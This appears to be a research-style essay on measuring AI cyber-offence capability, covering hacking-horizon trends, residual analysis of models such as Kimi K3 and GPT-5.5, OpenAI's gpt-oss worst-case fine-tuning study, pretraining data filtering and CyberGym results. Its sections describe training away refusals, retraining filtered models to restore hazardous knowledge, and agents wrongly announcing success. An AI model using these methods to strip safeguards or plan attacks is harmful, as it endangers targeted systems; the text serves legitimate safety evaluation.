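Whether hacking seems to be improving faster or slower than software can therefore depend on the token cap. A doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking is slightly slower than METR's 4.2 months for software, while 2.9 months would be much faster. Neither comparison gives hacking and software equal token budgets, because METR sets its own limits and checks whether they were large enough.

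### Why parallel trends don't settle the cause

Even if the two doubling times were exactly equal, they wouldn't show that persistence was responsible. Suppose that persistence *P* helps equally in both subjects, and that each also needs its own skill, *H* for hacking and *S* for software:

log₂(hacking horizon) = P + H

log₂(software horizon) = P + S.

Subtracting the software line from the hacking line removes *P* and leaves H − S. At the measured rates, the hacking horizon doubles about 2.6 times a year and the software horizon about 2.9 times, so hacking skill grew slightly less than software skill. But the difference would be the same whether persistence supplied all 2.6 doublings in hacking, with no growth in hacking skill, or none of them, so we can't use it to tell how much persistence contributed.

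Programming and hacking skills are likely to grow together, because an exploit is a program and finding a flaw usually means reading code closely. Developers can also train a model on both at the same time. And METR's "software" suite includes cybersecurity tasks, so the two sets of scores AISI compares partly measure the same skill.

Scores in less closely related subjects rise together too. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compared how 15 benchmarks rank the models tested on them. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Some of this correlation comes from comparing models released years apart, because a much newer model is better at almost everything.

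According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), UK AISI found in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on expert-level hacking tasks. The institute suggested that hacking skill may be emerging as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Two developers reaching the same level within weeks fits that explanation, but it would also fit if both had trained their models to hack.

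### Using residuals to find unusual models

Individual models are more informative than the overall trend. The method of residuals predicts each model's hacking score from its general ability, usually with a straight line:

hacking score = a + b × general index + residual.

A model with a positive residual hacks better than models of similar general ability usually do. If hacking ability depended only on general ability, the residuals would be small and look random.

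Epoch AI publishes indices that allow a version of this calculation. Its general index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the organisation then keeps *D* and α fixed and estimates *C* again from the benchmarks in one subject. A model with a general index of 155 and a maths index of 160 does as well at maths as one would expect from a model with a general index of 160. Its residual in maths is +5 points.

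The general index includes almost no hacking benchmarks, so Epoch adds 34 of them and refits the whole statistical model to produce the hacking index. Epoch also scales every subject's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. The indices can therefore show a sudden jump by one AI model, but not a long-run difference between subjects. If every developer had increased hacking training at the same time, the residuals wouldn't show it.

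Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) includes an earlier version of the hacking index, built from about fifteen benchmarks. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the hacking trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

A model's lead over the hacking trend is unusual only if it lacks an equal lead in general ability, and GPT-5.5 did lack one. Its general index was 158.7, while Epoch AI's trend line stood at 160.1 on its release date, which puts it a little over a month behind. Relative to the trends, its hacking was therefore about four months further along than its general ability. The evidence is weak because the upper end of the interval for its general index would put it about a month ahead of trend, which is also the lower end of the interval for hacking. The general trend line also runs through record-holders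 such as GPT-5.5 Pro, which is listed separately, and this makes the ordinary version look worse.

Epoch's table has no general index for Mythos Preview, so this comparison uses METR's software results instead. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* reports that the model was on trend on METR's 50% measure, although its horizon was too long for METR to measure reliably. Including the model barely changed METR's doubling time on the 80% measure. A model 7 months ahead in hacking but close to trend in software probably gained something specific to hacking. But METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview, while Epoch's 7 months refer to a stronger version from April. Epoch found that the early version was close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, so much of the apparent difference between hacking and software may come from comparing two versions.

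A positive residual can also reflect general persistence, not just hacking skill. If a general index relies heavily on questions that a model can answer in one go, a very persistent model will do better on long hacking tasks than the index predicts. The benchmarks behind most of Mythos Preview's jump include both ExploitBench, which requires advanced technique, and UK AISI's cyber ranges, which require sustained work.

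Programming ability can also produce a positive residual. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Anthropic's models do better at software than their general index predicts. A Claude model might hack unusually well because it programs unusually well. A better test would predict hacking scores from an index of long software tasks, which need both programming and persistence. Any remaining residual would be a closer measure of hacking skill.

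### Open-weight models on short and long tests

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are useful for this method because testers have compared them with earlier closed models on both short and long hacking tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

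The lower end of the range comes from the narrow tasks and the upper end from the cyber ranges. Epoch's general index, in brackets below, gives a rough residual for each kind of test:

| Model | Closed model it matched on narrow tasks | Closed model it matched on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (152.0) | Claude Opus 4.6 (155.0) | Claude Opus 4.5 (150.0) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (149.2) | Claude Opus 4.5 (150.0) | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (146.9) |

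GLM-5.2 performed like a model with a general index 3 points higher than its own on the narrow tasks, but 2 points lower on the long attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro also performed slightly above its index on the narrow tasks and more than 2 points below it on the long attack. Each index is uncertain by about 2 points either way, so none of these gaps is convincing on its own.

The drop from short tasks to long ones is a more reliable finding, because it appears in both models and doesn't depend on their general index scores being accurate. Those scores may be inflated, since Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. The matches on narrow tasks also held when UK AISI raised the budget to 50 million tokens and used more tasks, but the institute treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has so few of them.

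GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. The cause could be weak persistence or a missing skill, as with Sonnet 4.5's plateau on the same range, and UK AISI says the record of completed steps can't show which.

The comparison also gives each model the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of money. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Where fresh attempts help, the gap in months overstates the practical gap.

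### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, did relatively well on the long attack but poorly at developing exploits. UK AISI tested it jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) reported that the testers switched off the American models' safeguards and that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals don't explain the results.

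| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index | 152.0 | 157.3 | up to 162.5 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench flaws exploited as far as running any code (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

The 162.5 is Claude Fable 5's general index, the highest in Epoch's table among models released before Kimi K3. CAISI's summary doesn't name the models behind the American averages, so 162.5 is only a plausible upper figure for them.

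Kimi K3 scored 5.3 points higher than GLM-5.2 on the general index and completed six more steps on The Last Ones. Extending a line through these two Chinese models to an index score of 162.5 predicts about 23 steps, but the leading American models reached 28.5. The American models therefore seem to hack better than this trend in general ability would predict. However, a line through two models is a crude baseline, and adding a third could move it a good deal.

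Kimi K3 looks less unusual when compared with GPT-5.5, a closed model of similar general ability. GPT-5.5's general index is 158.7, and the gap between the two models is well within the combined uncertainty. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and Kimi K3 in 1 of 10, a difference that could easily be luck. In Lee and Brumley's tests of public models on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 took control of the program's execution for only one flaw, although its safeguards may have limited its performance.

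On average, Kimi K3 got about 60% as far through the long attack in The Last Ones as the leading models, and it completed the whole attack once. But it never produced a full exploit on ExploitBench, while the leading models did so for about half the flaws. This difference is hard to explain by persistence alone. It seems more likely that Kimi K3 lacks exploit technique, which The Last Ones may require less of because its designers planted a path through a weakly defended network.

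The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation, training one model on another's outputs, as a possible reason for the gap. A model trained that way on ordinary programming and office work could learn good habits for long tasks but see few working exploits, especially if the original model's safeguards blocked them. The scores fit that explanation, but they would look the same if Moonshot had done less hacking training of its own.

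## OpenAI's gpt-oss study: adding domain training to a finished model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that could already work as general agents. Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the larger one could become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained one version of the larger model on hacking and another on biology, then compared both with the original.

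The study is an ablation that adds hacking training to a finished model, gpt-oss. This training should have raised the model's scores a good deal if the original mainly lacked hacking skill, and less if it mainly lacked persistence.

### The attacker and the training

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, a strong reinforcement learning system and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. This attacker can collect training material but can't afford to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

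OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI then added the domain training to this version of the model.

General ability stayed only roughly fixed. Solving a CTF takes planning and recovery from errors as well as hacking skill, so practice on CTFs could improve general ability as well as hacking. But gpt-oss had already had extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks, and the researchers expected any further gains to be limited to the subject they trained it on.

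OpenAI trained the hacking version on 264 CTFs from high-school competitions, college competitions and a set with no assigned level. It kept the professional-level CTFs for the final test. It also held out Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 professional challenges, and used it to decide when to stop training. Because the model could browse the web, OpenAI blocked every site it could find with solutions.

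The final test also included five small cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. In the medium one, the agent has to move between several of an online shop's machines and exploit several weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each model made 30 attempts at every range in each of three conditions: with only the goal and a login key, with a rough plan as well, and with part of the code for a solution.

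### Almost no gain in hacking

On the professional CTFs, the hacking version scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored 3 percentage points below OpenAI's o3, a general model without this extra training. These scores count a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts.

Every model, including o3, scored 0% on the ranges without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some attempts succeeded with hints, whereas OpenAI reports in the model card that no model solved any range even with them. This may be because the paper's results are for a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card's are for the released one.

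A score of 0% also hides partial progress. If the training had taught the model to complete four steps of a five-step attack instead of two, it would still have scored zero on these ranges. UK AISI avoids this problem on The Last Ones by counting completed steps.

The researchers also tried to raise the CTF score by training gpt-oss to imitate successful runs by a forerunner of o3, and by having it propose several next actions at each step and choose the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

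They also estimated what brute repetition would achieve, using the formula

success within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α).

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α allows for attempts that tend to fail together. The attempts are independent if α is 1, but if it were 0.5, 100 attempts would have the same chance of success as only 10 independent ones. The researchers estimated from the fitted curve that reaching 75% on the professional CTFs would take 367 attempts per challenge. A well-funded attacker could afford that when searching open-source code in private, but hundreds of failures against a live system would probably attract attention.

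### Why the runs failed

Wallace and colleagues concluded that most types of failure they saw were failures of general agentic capability. The table sorts their examples.

| Reported failure | Ability it mainly reflects |
|---|---|
| Giving up too soon and guessing the answer | Persistence |
| Dropping a promising approach | Persistence, though it takes hacking skill to see that an approach is promising |
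| Misunderstanding time limits and wasting time on slow commands | Time management and tool use |
| Errors in parsing when using tools | Tool use |
| Making too little use of hints on the ranges | Following instructions |

None of these examples is specific to hacking. But the researchers didn't report how often each failure occurred, so we can't tell what share of the failed runs would have succeeded with a more persistent model. A model that lacks the right technique may also give up and guess, which looks like a lack of persistence in the record of the run.

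The range results are some evidence against the researchers' conclusion. OpenAI describes one of the easy ranges as needing little reasoning or planning, yet no model solved it unaided. If the model card is right that a rough plan didn't help, planning can't have been the only obstacle.

A later study, *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), examined why agents fail at penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. It separated failures caused by missing tools or knowledge from failures of search strategy and of keeping track of state. To test this distinction, the two researchers gave the agent the missing tools and instructions. This eliminated 68% of the failures on tasks of one to three steps, but 79% remained on attacks that required five to ten steps across several machines.

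That fits the gpt-oss analysis, since the failures that instructions can't fix are concentrated in long attacks. But instructions don't teach technique, so some of the remaining 79% may still be failures of skill.

If general weaknesses held gpt-oss back, a real attacker would gain more by spending money on a good scaffold than on more hacking data. OpenAI explored scaffolds less thoroughly. Outside reviewers recommended better ones for all the evaluations, but the company declined because it expected limited gains. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that scaffolds that track state and delegate work to other agents have raised hacking performance in other studies. Their worst-case estimate may therefore be too low.

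### Larger gains in weaker agents

Other researchers have obtained much larger gains from training on CTFs. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues collected 486 successful runs by two larger open-weight models and trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 to imitate those runs. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved before and after training.

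| Model | High-school tasks (91) | University tasks (192) | Professional tasks (40) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.8 → 53.8 | 1.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 10.0 | 13.3 → 18.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.4 → 71.4 | 2.6 → 5.7 | 12.5 → 17.5 | 20.1 → 25.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 → 83.5 | 4.7 → 10.4 | 5.0 → 17.5 | 22.0 → 31.9 |

The amount of training material can't easily explain why Qwen3 gained so much more than gpt-oss. Qwen3 trained on 486 runs from 274 challenges, and OpenAI used about as many challenges (264).

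Easier tests are part of the explanation. About half of the largest model's gain came from the high-school tasks. It gained 5.7 points on the university tasks, and OpenAI might have missed a gain of that size because its margins of error were several points wide on some tests.

The starting models also differed. Qwen3 may have learned from the recorded runs how to use a terminal, read the output and try something else after a failure. OpenAI's general training had already taught gpt-oss much of this. That would also explain why imitating successful runs helped Qwen3 but not gpt-oss.

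In the invented table of scores at the start, domain training added more points to a model that already had agentic training. These two studies suggest the opposite, that the weaker agent gains more. This can happen if practice on CTFs teaches general working habits as well as hacking, so that the two kinds of training partly replace each other.

A model may also learn bad habits from the recorded runs. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that CTF-Dojo accepts a run if it produces the right flag, without examining how the agent found it. A lucky guess or a shortcut can therefore become a training example.

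Zhuo and colleagues also gave agents public accounts of how people had solved the challenges, with the answers removed. With this help, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 46.4% of the challenges, up from 36.2%, even though fewer than a quarter of the challenges had a matching account. The model was just as persistent with the accounts as without them, so the difference came from knowledge.

Training on one narrow technique can work well too. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), reinforcement learning raised an agent's success rate at gaining administrator rights on unfamiliar Linux machines from 76% to between 87% and 90%. With longer training, its success rate stayed high on the machines it had practised on but fell on unfamiliar ones. Some versions had learned to try familiar exploits before seeing any evidence that they would work. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026)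 reports that training on 1,000 worked examples more than doubled Qwen3-32B's score on a penetration-testing benchmark, to 73%.

### The reverse experiment, and stronger models

The gpt-oss study added domain training without trying to change general ability. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes the reverse experiment in software. The researchers trained a larger Qwen model, Qwen3.5-122B, on 363 long office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and web research. None of the tasks involved programming, yet the model improved on SWE-Bench Pro, the test of changes to real software.

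The researchers attribute the improvement to "goal-directed execution", meaning keeping track of goals and the state of the task over a long piece of work. This is close to general agentic persistence. They compared runs from before and after the training and found the same changes in behaviour in office work and in programming. This is better evidence for persistence than a list of failures, because the training contained nothing about the subject of the test.

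In *Feyospace-v1*, Li, W and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the gpt-oss study on stronger models. They gave security and coding training to three newer open-weight models, including Qwen3.5-122B, and report average improvements of 23.76% on CyberGym and 10.49% on CTFs. Qwen3.5-122B has now received mainly security training in this study and office training in another. Running the same hacking tests on the original model and both trained versions would show directly which kind of training adds more.

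OpenAI's experiment is becoming harder to repeat cleanly, because developers now include hacking practice in general training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a general model whose reinforcement learning included reproducing real vulnerabilities. Adding hacking training to such a model would show only the effect of more hacking training, because the original model had already received some.

Open-weight models have also improved at the things gpt-oss did badly. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 kept track of its attacks, interpreted feedback from tools and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios, but Kimi K3 has since solved some of it. A model with fewer general weaknesses might benefit more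 from hacking training than gpt-oss did in 2025.

### Why biology improved more

The biology version of gpt-oss improved substantially on many of its tests. It beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge but scored below o3 on the other in-house tests. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3.

Wallace and colleagues credit most of the gain in biology to the removal of refusals and better use of a web browser, so the gain doesn't show that domain training works better in biology than in hacking. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. Once it stopped refusing and had completed its training, it scored above the human experts' baseline, but some of that rise came from the end of refusals rather than from added knowledge.

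Neither change could do much for hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests. The hacking version also had web access, but it didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most of the biology tests consist of questions whose answers may be on a web page, but in a CTF the agent has to make an attack work on a particular machine.

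In biology, the researchers added training material on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, because the model trailed experts most at this. After the training, the model still fell short of the experts. Domain data alone therefore had limited effects in both biology and cybersecurity.

### Why voting didn't help

The researchers also tried using more computing power on each biology question by having several copies of the model answer independently and taking the most common answer. This did not improve accuracy.

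Simple arithmetic suggests a reason. Suppose three copies of a model vote on a question with two possible answers. If each copy is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time. Voting makes the model's answers more consistent, which helps on questions it usually gets right and hurts by the same amount on those it usually gets wrong. Voting also can't supply a fact the model lacks, because every copy lacks it.

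In a CTF, the flag proves which attempt succeeded, so one success in 12 is enough, even if the other 11 failed in the same way. The model has no such way to check its answers to biology questions, like those on HealthBench.

### Halving the data, or filtering it out

Gpt-oss also provides a rough test of removing domain knowledge. Before its first stage of training, OpenAI cut several biology datasets to about half their size and filtered out some hazardous material. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that performs about as well on general tests but was trained without the same cuts. After they trained both models not to refuse, the two did about equally well on biology, so gpt-oss was no worse at biology than expected from its general ability.

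Stricter filtering had a much larger effect in *Deep Ignorance*, a study published the same month. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on either ordinary or filtered text. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology, or 8 to 9% of all documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on one kind of test about that subject, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

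O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models withstood when developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. This is still not much training in absolute terms, since the attack took about 17 hours on two processors. The researchers think finding good training text would be the bigger obstacle for an attacker.

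The two studies removed very different amounts of data. If 100 documents mention a fact, halving the dataset leaves about 50 of them, and a model can still learn the fact from those. A filter that catches nearly all 100 leaves little to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues also made a better-controlled comparison, between models with the same design and amount of training, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in many ways that could have masked a small loss.

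Size may matter too, since gpt-oss has about 17 times as many parameters and might need fewer examples to learn a fact, but the available evidence suggests the opposite. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford found that filtering hurt larger models more in the filtered subject. But their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, so it isn't clear whether the pattern holds at the size of gpt-oss.

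Later work has made lost knowledge even harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data for a one-billion-parameter model and also trained the model against medical knowledge at intervals during its first stage of training. To match an unfiltered model on medical text, it needed more than 20 times as much further training as a model trained with filtering alone.

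None of these experiments tried to filter out hacking, which would probably be harder. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small part of the training text. Details of particular software flaws may fit that description, but programming skill comes from a vast amount of ordinary code. Models also learn much of the technique of attack by practicing on tasks, and a developer would have to withhold that practice separately, as Anthropic has since done with a commercial model.

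Filtering also didn't stop the models from using dangerous facts that someone else supplied. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard to answer unaided but trivial with a summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models did well with the summary. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material, made the summaries much less useful to them. But no combination of safeguards worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the summary.

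## Giving agents cyber knowledge at test time: skill documents and CyberGym

A tester can give a hacking agent written information, much as O'Brien and colleagues gave summaries to their filtered biology models. If the agent's score rises, the text supplied something the agent lacked. An unchanged score is harder to interpret because the task may not have required the information, the agent may already have had it, or the agent may have been unable to turn it into a working attack.

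### A CTF agent with four levels of written guidance

An Agent Skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and examples, that an agent can consult while it works. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam et al., 2026) examines whether such documents make an agent better at hacking. It reanalyses 180 runs from an experiment described in full in *STRIATUM-CTF* (Hugglestone, Chacko et al., 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5, equipped with standard security tools, attempted each of 15 CTFs three times under each of four conditions.

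| Written guidance | Tokens | Successes (of 45) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions only | 591 | 35 | 77.8% |
| Lessons from earlier runs | 12,865 | 37 | 82.2% |
| Attack templates | 17,253 | 38 | 84.4% |
| Lessons, templates and a guide to using them | 36,001 | 39 | 86.7% |

With sixty times as much text, agents had four more successes, a gain of 8.9 percentage points. Chacko and colleagues compare this with an average gain of 16.2 points across 11 other fields and conclude that written procedures matter less in hacking.

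The sample is too small to support much of that. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −6.8 to +24.6 points, which includes both zero and 16.2. By the usual formula, a study needs nearly 290 independent runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 8.9 points, and this one had 45. It also tested only one model in one scaffold. In all four conditions, a person typed "Continue" about every ten minutes to keep the agent working, so some of the agent's persistence came from the operator.

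### Where the guidance made a difference

The agent solved nine of the 15 challenges on every attempt, whichever documents it was given. On the other six, its success rate rose from 44.4% with tool descriptions alone to 66.7% with all the documents. This gain is large but uncertain, because it rests on 18 runs per condition. Much of it came from one challenge, which the agent solved on all three attempts with the full set of documents and never without the full set.

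In another of the six, the agent had to recover a PIN from small differences in how long a program took to run. Without the attack templates, it failed every attempt. It used symbolic execution, which works out what input leads to a given point in a program and doesn't help with timing. With the templates, it succeeded in two of three attempts. Timing attacks are covered in textbooks, so Sonnet 4.5 had very probably read about them, and the template may have served as a reminder rather than as new knowledge.

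Extra documents sometimes seemed to hurt the agent's performance. With the full set, it recovered the PIN only once in three attempts. On a challenge that involved analysing a device's power use, it succeeded three times out of three with only the tool descriptions and once with the full set. The operator noted that with the most guidance, the agent occasionally "forgets things and ignores instructions". A long document may add to an agent's knowledge while making it worse at keeping track of its task, and the score measures only the net effect.

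### Does feedback replace written procedure?

Chacko and colleagues attribute the small gain to the quality of the feedback. The agent's specialised tools reject badly formed commands and return structured results, and an attack on a CTF visibly succeeds or fails within seconds. An agent that sees its mistakes this quickly needs a written procedure less. If this explanation is right, an agent can partly make up for missing knowledge by checking its results and recovering from errors.

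If their explanation is right, documents should help more when the feedback is worse. The experiment can't test this, because the agent had the same tools in all four conditions. Hugglestone and colleagues propose repeating it with an ordinary command line instead of the structured tools.

A related experiment gave the opposite result. *CortexCTI* (2026) varied written playbooks and structured tools on four tasks in threat intelligence, the defensive work of analysing information about attackers. Scores run from 0 to 1.

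| | No playbook | Playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary command line | 0.508 | 0.563 |
| Structured tools | 0.738 | 0.908 |

The playbooks added 0.055 with the command line and 0.170 with the structured tools, so good tools made written guidance more useful. But these tasks don't involve attacks, and the feedback from an attack may work differently.

The 16.2-point figure comes from an early version of *SkillsBench*, a benchmark by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026). The current version has 87 tasks in eight fields and an average gain of 16.6 points. On its seven cybersecurity tasks, which are mostly defensive, Skills raised the success rate from 29.5% to 48.4%. Two of these tasks, detecting an intrusion and auditing software for vulnerable components, account for the entire gain. The average change on the other five works out to about −2 points, so the overall gain is weak evidence against the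 idea that written guidance helps little in security.

Length may also explain the weak result for the CTF agent. Li and colleagues found that short and standard-length documents raised success by about 20 points, while the longest raised it by only 0.7, although only five tasks had documents that long. Agents normally open a Skill when they need it, but the CTF agent received everything at the start.

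The difficulty of the challenges also matters, because an agent that already succeeds 78% of the time has little room to improve. At least eight of the 15 challenges came from public practice material that Sonnet 4.5 may have seen in training. But the agent wasn't relying only on memory. In November 2025 the same system, with all its documents, won a student competition with new challenges, scoring 215 points to the runner-up's 205 in a field of more than 30 registered teams. Hugglestone and colleagues credit its speed and its "tireless, systematic retrying of failed exploits", which is closer to persistence than to knowledge.

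### Telling the agent more about the flaw

CyberGym, the benchmark of 1,507 known software flaws, has much larger samples and harder tasks. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 at each of the benchmark's four information levels, using a general coding scaffold called OpenHands and allowing up to 100 steps per task.

| Information given | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|
| Code only | 3.5% |
| Code and a description of the flaw | 9.4% |
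| The above and a trace of the crash | 13.1% |
| The above, the patch and the repaired code | 17.1% |

Giving the agent facts about the flaw raised its success rate nearly fivefold, but it still failed on 83% of tasks when given all of those facts. They included the patch, which typically changes about seven lines in one file. The agent still needed technique to construct an input that would pass through the rest of the program and reach the faulty lines.

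Some of the remaining failures came from a lack of persistence. The agent gave up early or wrongly announced success in 30% of cases when it had only the code and in 26% when it had all the information, so the extra information made little difference. The limit of 100 steps may also have cut off some runs that were making progress.

Letting a model think for longer could help as much as giving it more information. On a sample of 300 tasks, given only the description and the same step limit, GPT-5 solved 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. This 14.3-point gain is slightly larger than the 13.6 points GPT-4.1 gained between the first level and the last. The other three models tested with longer reasoning gained only two or three points from it.

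Exploit development shows a similar pattern when agents get a stronger hint. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, agents succeeded in 7.5% of 495 runs when they started without a proof of concept (an input that triggers the bug) and in 22.8% when they received one. Even with a proof of concept, about 77% of runs failed.

### General scaffolds and hacking scaffolds

A scaffold can also provide domain knowledge through its instructions and hacking tools. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in two general coding scaffolds and two built for CTFs, at an average cost of about $2 per task. Each agent received the code and the description.

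| Scaffold | Built for | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | General coding | 9.4% |
| Codex | General coding | 7.4% |
| Cybench agent | CTFs | 9.0% |
| EnIGMA | CTFs | 7.2% |

Designing a scaffold for hacking gave no visible advantage. But the four scaffolds often succeeded on different tasks, and 18.4% of tasks were solved by at least one of them, nearly twice the success rate of the best single scaffold.

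Wang and colleagues take the small overlap as a sign that the scaffolds have complementary strengths. GPT-4.1 did work differently across them, writing more Python scripts in the CTF scaffolds and chaining more shell commands in OpenHands. But four runs in the same scaffold would also solve more tasks in total than any single run, just as ten short runs usually beat one long run in UK AISI's budget study. Without repeated runs in one scaffold for comparison, we can't tell how much of the difference in solved tasks came from the scaffolds and how much from luck.

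The comparison may also have put the hacking scaffolds at a disadvantage. The researchers removed EnIGMA's worked demonstrations, which could have taught some technique, and the Cybench agent could take in only 6,000 tokens at a time.

### Flaws from before and after the knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends. If models reproduce old flaws by remembering public reports about them, they should do worse on flaws disclosed after that date. Wang and colleagues tested this on four models, using the CyberGym level that gives the model a description of the flaw.

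| Model | Disclosed before cutoff | Disclosed after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and three of the four models did slightly better on the newer flaws. The possible exception is GPT-4.1, which solved 8 of the 142 newer tasks but would have solved about 14 at its rate on the older ones. Given only the code, however, it found 5 of the 142, or 3.5%, the same rate as on the whole benchmark.

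These groups are too small to rule out a moderate effect of memory. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) made the same comparison for 100 flaws in the Linux kernel and found small drops after the cutoff, from 48.3% to 45.2% at one reasoning setting and from 58.6% to 52.4% at a higher one. Only 42 of the flaws were newer, so the larger drop amounts to two or three tasks.

Memory may matter more in CTFs, because players publish full solutions. *CTFusion* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 solved 16.9% of an older public set of challenges but only 7.1% in live competitions, and other models showed a similar gap. The live challenges may have been harder, so *CTFusion* presents the comparison as only suggestive.

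The cutoff split tests only whether a model remembers a particular flaw. A model could do equally well on old and new flaws and still depend heavily on what it learned in training about memory errors and file formats, since that knowledge applies to both.

### Where CyberGym stands now

These scores are now out of date. According to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026 when given the code and a description, and several companies have since claimed more than 90%. Some of the remaining failures are due to faults in the benchmark, such as descriptions that don't match the patch, so small differences between top scores mean little.

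CyberGym's original developers have built a harder successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026). It tests whether agents can find a flaw, write an input that triggers it and then repair it, using 920 flaws in 139 projects.

The rise on the old benchmark is still informative. GPT-4.1 reached 17.1% with the patch, while Mythos Preview reached 83.1% without it, so the newer model's lead can't come from having more information about each flaw. It must have had better technique, more persistence, better general reasoning or some memory of the tasks. Memory is hard to rule out because CyberGym's newest flaws date from April 2025, so the cutoff split has no unseen flaws for a model trained on later text. Rebuilding a benchmark with recent vulnerabilities, as testers have since done with ExploitBench, avoids this problem.

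### Does the model already know it?

When a skill document doesn't improve an agent's performance, domain knowledge may be unimportant for the task, or the model may have already learned it in training. The easiest check is to ask the model beforehand, without tools, the questions that the document answers.

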